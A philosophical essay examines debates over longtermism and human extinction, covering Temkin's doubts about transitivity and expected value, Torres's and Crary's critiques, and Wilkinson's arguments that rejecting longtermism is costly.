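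Horta objected that giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem. Temkin largely agrees, but answers that he is looking for the truth, which may be unhelpful.

### What is left of the Extinction argument

Temkin's puzzles don't show that peace, the 99% war and the 100% war form a cycle, so Parfit can keep his ranking of the three. A critic could still use Temkin's idea to question Parfit's comparison of the two steps, though Temkin doesn't apply it this way himself.

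Parfit's claim that the step from 99% to 100% is very much greater than the step from peace to 99% requires the 99% war to have the same value whether we compare it with peace or with extinction. It may not if value is essentially comparative. The war's victims stand out when we compare it with peace, whereas the future it leaves humanity stands out when we compare it with extinction. If different considerations matter in the two comparisons, there may be no common scale on which one loss is a multiple of the other.

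The arithmetic has a similar problem. Extinction might prevent a million times as many lives as the 99% war would end, but the loss is a million times as great only if the value of lives adds up at a constant rate. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion denies that it always does. But Parfit hoped that future lives would be at least as good as ours, and Temkin himself thinks that quantity matters when we compare things of similar quality. His work therefore counts more against the claim that the loss is a million times as great than against the claim that it is "very much greater", and it gives no reason to doubt that extinction would be terrible.

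Ben Yeoh, who interviewed Temkin for the podcast, argues in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* (2025) that much longtermist reasoning puts all possible futures on a single transitive scale of welfare and then maximises expected value. He argues that Temkin's examples cast doubt on that scale. This is a serious problem for choosing between futures that differ in both size and quality, but less of a problem for the judgement that a good future is better than none.

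### Temkin on longtermism

Temkin supervised Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), a founding text of longtermism. It argues that what matters most, in expectation, is how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. On Then Do Better, Temkin calls the thesis brilliant and credits Parfit with exposing a huge gap in moral thinking about future generations. His main complaint is that longtermists let expected utility theory determine their conclusions. He has challenged at least three of its axioms, including transitivity, and thinks the theory should be one consideration among several.

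In *Being Good in a World of Need*, Temkin illustrates his worry with an invented choice between two projects. One would certainly give 100 million desperately poor people long and good lives. The other would build an asteroid deflector with a one in a thousand chance of working, to guard against a collision that has a one in 250,000 chance of happening in the next 200 years. The deflector would improve humanity's chances of survival by only four in a billion, but the future at stake is so large that the deflector's expected value is 43 times that of helping the poor. Adding a backup for one of its parts would also have a higher expected value than helping the poor, as would adding a backup for that backup.

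Temkin would help the poor. He grants that longtermists know of much better ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but points out that once they had paid for those, their method would still commit them to choosing the deflector over helping the poor. This objection doesn't depend on cycles, because someone could rank peace and the two wars exactly as Parfit did and still refuse to give up a certain rescue for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

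In the interview Temkin also asks why longtermists care so much about humans. If only the total amount of happiness mattered, it would be cheaper to engineer cockroaches that feel a little more pleasure and send billions of them into space. He suspects that people prefer humans because they value things like art, which no number of small pleasures could match. This preference is a problem for the total view, but Parfit's second group would agree with him.

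Temkin adds that the universe probably contains many other beings with good lives, and that life will evolve again if we die out, so our presence makes little difference to the whole. This reply mostly fails on the total view, because if the value of lives adds up, losing 10¹⁶ lives is just as bad however many others exist elsewhere. The loss would be smaller only if our extinction allowed beings to live who otherwise would not have.

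## Torres and Crary against longtermism

Temkin objects to how longtermists calculate, but he admires their founding text. Émile Torres, a philosopher, historian and former longtermist, argued in two 2021 essays that longtermism is dangerous. The first, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, appeared in Current Affairs, and the second in Aeon. The philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermists ask the wrong questions altogether, and that their theory protects the institutions that cause the most harm.

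### Atrocities as "mere ripples"

Torres begins with the kind of population estimate on which the Extinction argument relies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's long-term potential, calculated that 10²³ biological humans could live in our cosmic neighbourhood. Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of those future people. That share is 10 billion people, so on a simple count of people, benefiting them does more good.

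Bostrom wrote that even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argues that this view trivialises the Holocaust and gives people an excuse to ignore future atrocities. Torres's main example is climate change. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for AI. Longtermists therefore rank it lower, despite the suffering it will cause.

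Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, wrote a long reply, and Torres answered much of it line by line in *A Harmful Idea*. Balwit points out that just after calling the collapse of civilisation a recoverable setback, Bostrom suggests viewing both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Torres answers that this remark makes no difference to Bostrom's priorities. Balwit is right that a loss doesn't shrink because another is larger, but Torres is right that the ranking affects who gets help, since money is limited. Balwit adds that longtermists spend less on climate change partly because others already spend a lot on it. That is a sensible reason whatever one thinks of ripple effects.

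Another common objection is that Torres confuses longtermism with technological utopianism. Torres takes humanity's "potential" to mean colonising space, replacing humans with a superior species and creating at least 10⁵⁸ happy people in computer simulations. Some longtermists want none of this, and moderate ones say only that the long-term future is a key priority. Torres replies that the target is the version of longtermism found in Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. The objection is fair, but Torres's worry doesn't depend on utopianism. If 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, outside any simulation, extinction would prevent 250 million lives for each of the 40 million civilian deaths that Torres attributes to the Second World War.

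Torres also attacks a passage in Beckstead's dissertation. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country seemed substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Balwit replied that Beckstead values the lives themselves equally, and that in practice donations go further in poor countries. Torres thinks a theory is flawed if it needs such contingent facts to reach the right answer. The same problem arises for anyone who counts indirect effects, since they have some reason to save the person who will help the most others. But longtermists give indirect effects far more weight than most people do.

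### People as containers of value

According to Torres, total utilitarians treat people as interchangeable "containers" of value. On the total view, if one person dies and an equally happy person comes into existence, the sum of well-being stays the same. Apart from the survivors' grief, a friend's death is then no worse than a possible stranger never being conceived.

Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill having to flip a coin to choose between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this amount.

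Torres gives a more vivid case in the reply to Balwit. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy builds a device that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If the lost well-being is the same, a strict total utilitarian who would torture Joey to stop him must be willing to torture Suzy too. Torres thinks torturing Suzy is plainly impermissible, even if torturing Joey is permissible.

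This is a strong objection to total utilitarianism as a theory of right action. It is weaker against people who use the total view only to rank outcomes, since they can say that Joey wrongs his victims and Suzy wrongs nobody. They can also use Parfit's idea of existential benefits to deny that people are mere containers, because a good life is good for the person who lives it. But people remain just as replaceable, because if only the total matters, creating one happy person still makes up for the loss of another.

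### Could longtermism excuse extreme means?

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermism could justify mass killing. If a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth millions of lives, killing millions of people to achieve it could be worth it. Torres borrows an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who is sympathetic to longtermism, in which the American president learns that someone in Germany is building a weapon with a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the person is. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. By this arithmetic, destroying the whole country with nuclear weapons seems to be worth it.

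Longtermists can answer that a nuclear attack on Germany might start a wider war and make extinction more likely. That is probably true, but it is not the main reason to avoid killing 80 million people. A better answer is that longtermism is compatible with moral limits on means. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) defines longtermism as a claim about which options are better, not about what we must do, let alone do by any means necessary. He notes that even Greaves and MacAskill's version about duty applies only where there are no serious moral constraints, as when people decide where to donate.

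That restriction is hard to reconcile with the Stakes Principle, under which ordinary constraints and permissions no longer apply when enough value is at stake. The stakes in Häggström's example are about as high as they could be. Longtermists who want to protect the Germans have to say that huge stakes can override our permission to spend money on ourselves but not the prohibition on killing. Many people would accept that distinction, but it needs a justification other than the size of the future.

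The utilitarian Peter Singer shares some of Torres's worry, although he wrote in 2013, with Beckstead and Matthew Wage, that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations. In *The hinge of history*, Singer (2021) credits Torres with showing that a focus on existential risk can shrink other problems to almost nothing while providing a rationale for almost anything that helps us survive. He compares this to how Marx's vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He doesn't accuse today's longtermists of wanting atrocities, but points out that Marx never foresaw a regime terrorising people in his name.

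The comparison with Marx is a reason for caution, not a refutation, because a view can be true and still be dangerous when misused. Singer treats it that way. He recommends reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now, and thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else. Longtermists could accept his moral outlook but dispute that estimate. Häggström's example is different, because if longtermism required destroying Germany, most people would take that as evidence that it is false.

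### Going extinct and being extinct

The book *Human Extinction* (2024) sets out Torres's own view, which Torres applies to AI in the article *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). The article separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether being extinct matters as well.

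| View | When the last person dies in a catastrophe | If everyone freely chose to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The badness stops rising | Extinction would not be bad |
| Further-loss | The badness jumps | Extinction would still be very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Things start to get better | Extinction would be good |

Parfit held a further-loss view, Narveson an equivalence view, and Benatar is a pro-extinctionist. Torres says, "I am not a pro-extinctionist", and describes their own position as a qualified equivalence view. Torres also has some sympathy for the pessimistic and environmental arguments for extinction, and for a further-loss view they call humanism.

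Torres still thinks we should try hard to prevent extinction, because of the suffering and death it would involve. A catastrophe that kills everyone might also be worse for its victims than an ordinary one, since they would know that nothing they cared about would continue. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) calls such catastrophes different in kind from others, whereas the article on superintelligence says equivalence theorists see only a difference of degree. The two claims may be compatible if the first is about what the victims go through and the second is about whether anything is lost after they die.

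Torres also points out that longtermists often use "human" very broadly. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. If a superintelligence that fits this definition killed every member of our species, humanity might not count as extinct. Torres suggests that if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, some longtermists could count as pro-extinctionists, because they would welcome a future in which another species replaces ours.

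The bioethicist Murilo Vilaça agrees that extinction is an important topic, but maintains in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026) that Torres's argument needs correcting at several points. One difficulty comes from Parfit. Torres denies that being extinct is bad, since nobody would be there to suffer from it. Yet Torres also wants us to make sacrifices, such as limiting climate change, for people who will live thousands of years from now. Because of the non-identity problem, a damaged climate may not be worse for any of them. To explain why we should protect them, Torres needs a principle that doesn't require a victim who is worse off, and must then explain why that principle doesn't also condemn extinction.

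### Crary on the detached standpoint

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) objects to the starting point of this debate. She traces longtermism to effective altruism, the movement that Ord and MacAskill founded to help people do the most good with their money and time. Effective altruists try to judge well-being from a detached standpoint, which the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. This lets them compare benefits to a poor person today, an animal on a factory farm and someone born in a million years.

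Crary argues that the social causes of harm are invisible from this standpoint. Anti-racist and Indigenous movements protest against social arrangements that keep producing the same suffering. To recognise these arrangements as unjust, we have to know how they arose and who benefits from them, and they persist partly because that history is hidden. People who only measure how much well-being an action adds will therefore fund medicine or schooling and leave the arrangements in place.

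Jeff Sebo and Singer have replied that nothing stops effective altruists from evaluating social movements or using the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. Crary answers that effective altruists' detached method still prevents them from understanding what those movements are fighting. Her answer seems to need more argument, because someone could study the history of colonialism to understand a harm and then compare it with other harms. Crary would need to show that comparing harms destroys that understanding, not just that effective altruists have often neglected history.

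If Crary is right, the consequences for the Extinction argument are drastic. Parfit thought that adding happy people makes the world better, and Narveson denied it. Crary thinks they have no coherent abstract question to disagree about, and that population ethicists should "dissolve not solve" their puzzles.

Crary also thinks longtermism works as an ideology. In her view, it has succeeded because it does not examine the economic system that made its donors rich, and lets them see themselves as humanity's saviours. Wealthy foundations can then shape public life without answering to voters. She complains that when Ord and MacAskill discuss climate change, they consider clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements but not deep social change. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as rhetoric because he then recommends donating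 to effective charities. She also sees a racist strain in treating climate change as less urgent, since its harms fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups.

The objection that Torres ignores moderate longtermists doesn't work against Crary, who says her argument applies to both the weak and strong versions. Singer's advice to focus on poverty and education wouldn't satisfy her either, since she thinks effective altruism has the same flaw. A theory can be true and still be convenient for rich people, so the charge of ideology can't show by itself that longtermism is false. If the detached standpoint is a mistake, ideology helps explain why so many people made it. If it isn't, the charge is still a good reason to look closely at who pays for the research.

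### "Ideological cover to big AI"

In April 2026 Crary extended this charge to AI companies in a public talk. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) also says that longtermism came before effective altruism, whereas her earlier essay described it as an outgrowth of effective altruism. She now says that Bostrom took up ideas from the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, and made them respectable among academic philosophers. In her account, Ord and MacAskill then presented longtermism to a wide audience without mentioning transhumanism.

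Crary argues that AI leaders benefit from longtermism. If the fate of trillions of future people depends on building artificial general intelligence safely, the loss of privacy, exploitation of workers and energy use that AI causes today seem minor by comparison. Building it can also look like charity, and she quotes Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy". She proposes keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting the humanities and social sciences.

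This is a plausible account of how companies can use longtermist language, but people who worry about existential risk have also been among the industry's fiercest opponents. Crary herself mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, who wants AI research halted and rogue data centres destroyed by airstrikes if necessary, a position that is hard to see as cover for the industry.

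Crary also doubts that language models will become "agentic" and improve themselves, but much of this doubt is now out of date. Models work as agents on long software tasks, write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research. They may still lack agency in her sense, which requires stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it, but they evidently don't need it to speed up AI development. Her moral argument doesn't depend on these doubts, because present harms could deserve attention even if the technology is as powerful as its makers hope.

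### What it costs to reject longtermism

Many critics think that longtermism fails on moral grounds, whatever the facts about the future. Wilkinson names Crary among them and tries to show how much they would have to give up. He asks whether a small chance of improving the long-term future could be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive. He makes the case hard for longtermists by assuming the chance is at most one in 1,000 and that the future people we help would be different from those who would otherwise have lived.

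He first leaves out the risk. Suppose that Ann is alive now, and that either Ben and Cara or Dan and Eve will live later. All their lives are worth living, but some are great and others merely okay.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | great | okay | okay | never exists | never exists |
| Great future | okay | never exists | never exists | great | great |
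| Great future, rearranged | great | great | okay | never exists | never exists |

The last two outcomes both contain two great lives and one okay life. If it doesn't matter who lives which life, the outcomes are equally good. The rearranged outcome is better than the great present, because the same people exist in both, Ben gains and nobody loses. By transitivity, the great future is then better than the great present. To deny this, critics must reject transitivity, hold that it matters who lives which life, or deny that an outcome is better when the same people exist, someone gains and nobody loses.

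Many person-affecting theorists would say that it matters who has the better lives. Wilkinson's second proof replaces the principle that it doesn't matter with a weaker one, that outcomes with the same number of people can always be compared. He arranges three outcomes in a ring, much like Parfit's case of Tom, Dick and Harry, so that each is related to the next as the great present is to the great future. If a great future is never better, all three must be equally good. But improving one person's life in one of them would then make it better than the one beside it, so there would be a great future that is better after all.

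Next he adds risk. We start with a great future that is certain and replace it with a slightly less certain but vastly better one, and repeat this until the chance of success is one in 1,000. If every replacement is an improvement, transitivity implies that the final gamble is better than the certain benefit to people alive now. To avoid this conclusion, critics who accept transitivity must say that at some point no gain, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability. That sounds absurd, but so does always giving up a certain rescue for a small chance of something better. Temkin, who would help the poor instead of building the asteroid deflector, can also avoid the conclusion by rejecting transitivity.

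These results don't depend on the claim that creating more happy people makes the world better, which Crary treats as essential to longtermism. To extend them to larger future populations, Wilkinson mostly needs only one further assumption, that adding a person with an excellent life doesn't make an otherwise improved outcome worse. But in all of his comparisons, some people exist in the future whichever option we choose. The comparisons therefore support making the future better or larger, but don't settle Parfit's question of whether having a future is better than having none.

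Torres, who says we should care equally about people whenever they live, could accept the first result and still deny that being extinct is bad. Crary could refuse to rank such bare lists of lives. But she too wants a "just and livable future", and if she thinks we should give something up for it, she needs her own explanation of why a better future for people who don't yet exist justifies a sacrifice by people who do. Wilkinson suspects that giving up one of his principles would be worse than accepting longtermism, and thinks critics would do better to dispute factual claims, such as the claim that we can predictably improve the far future.
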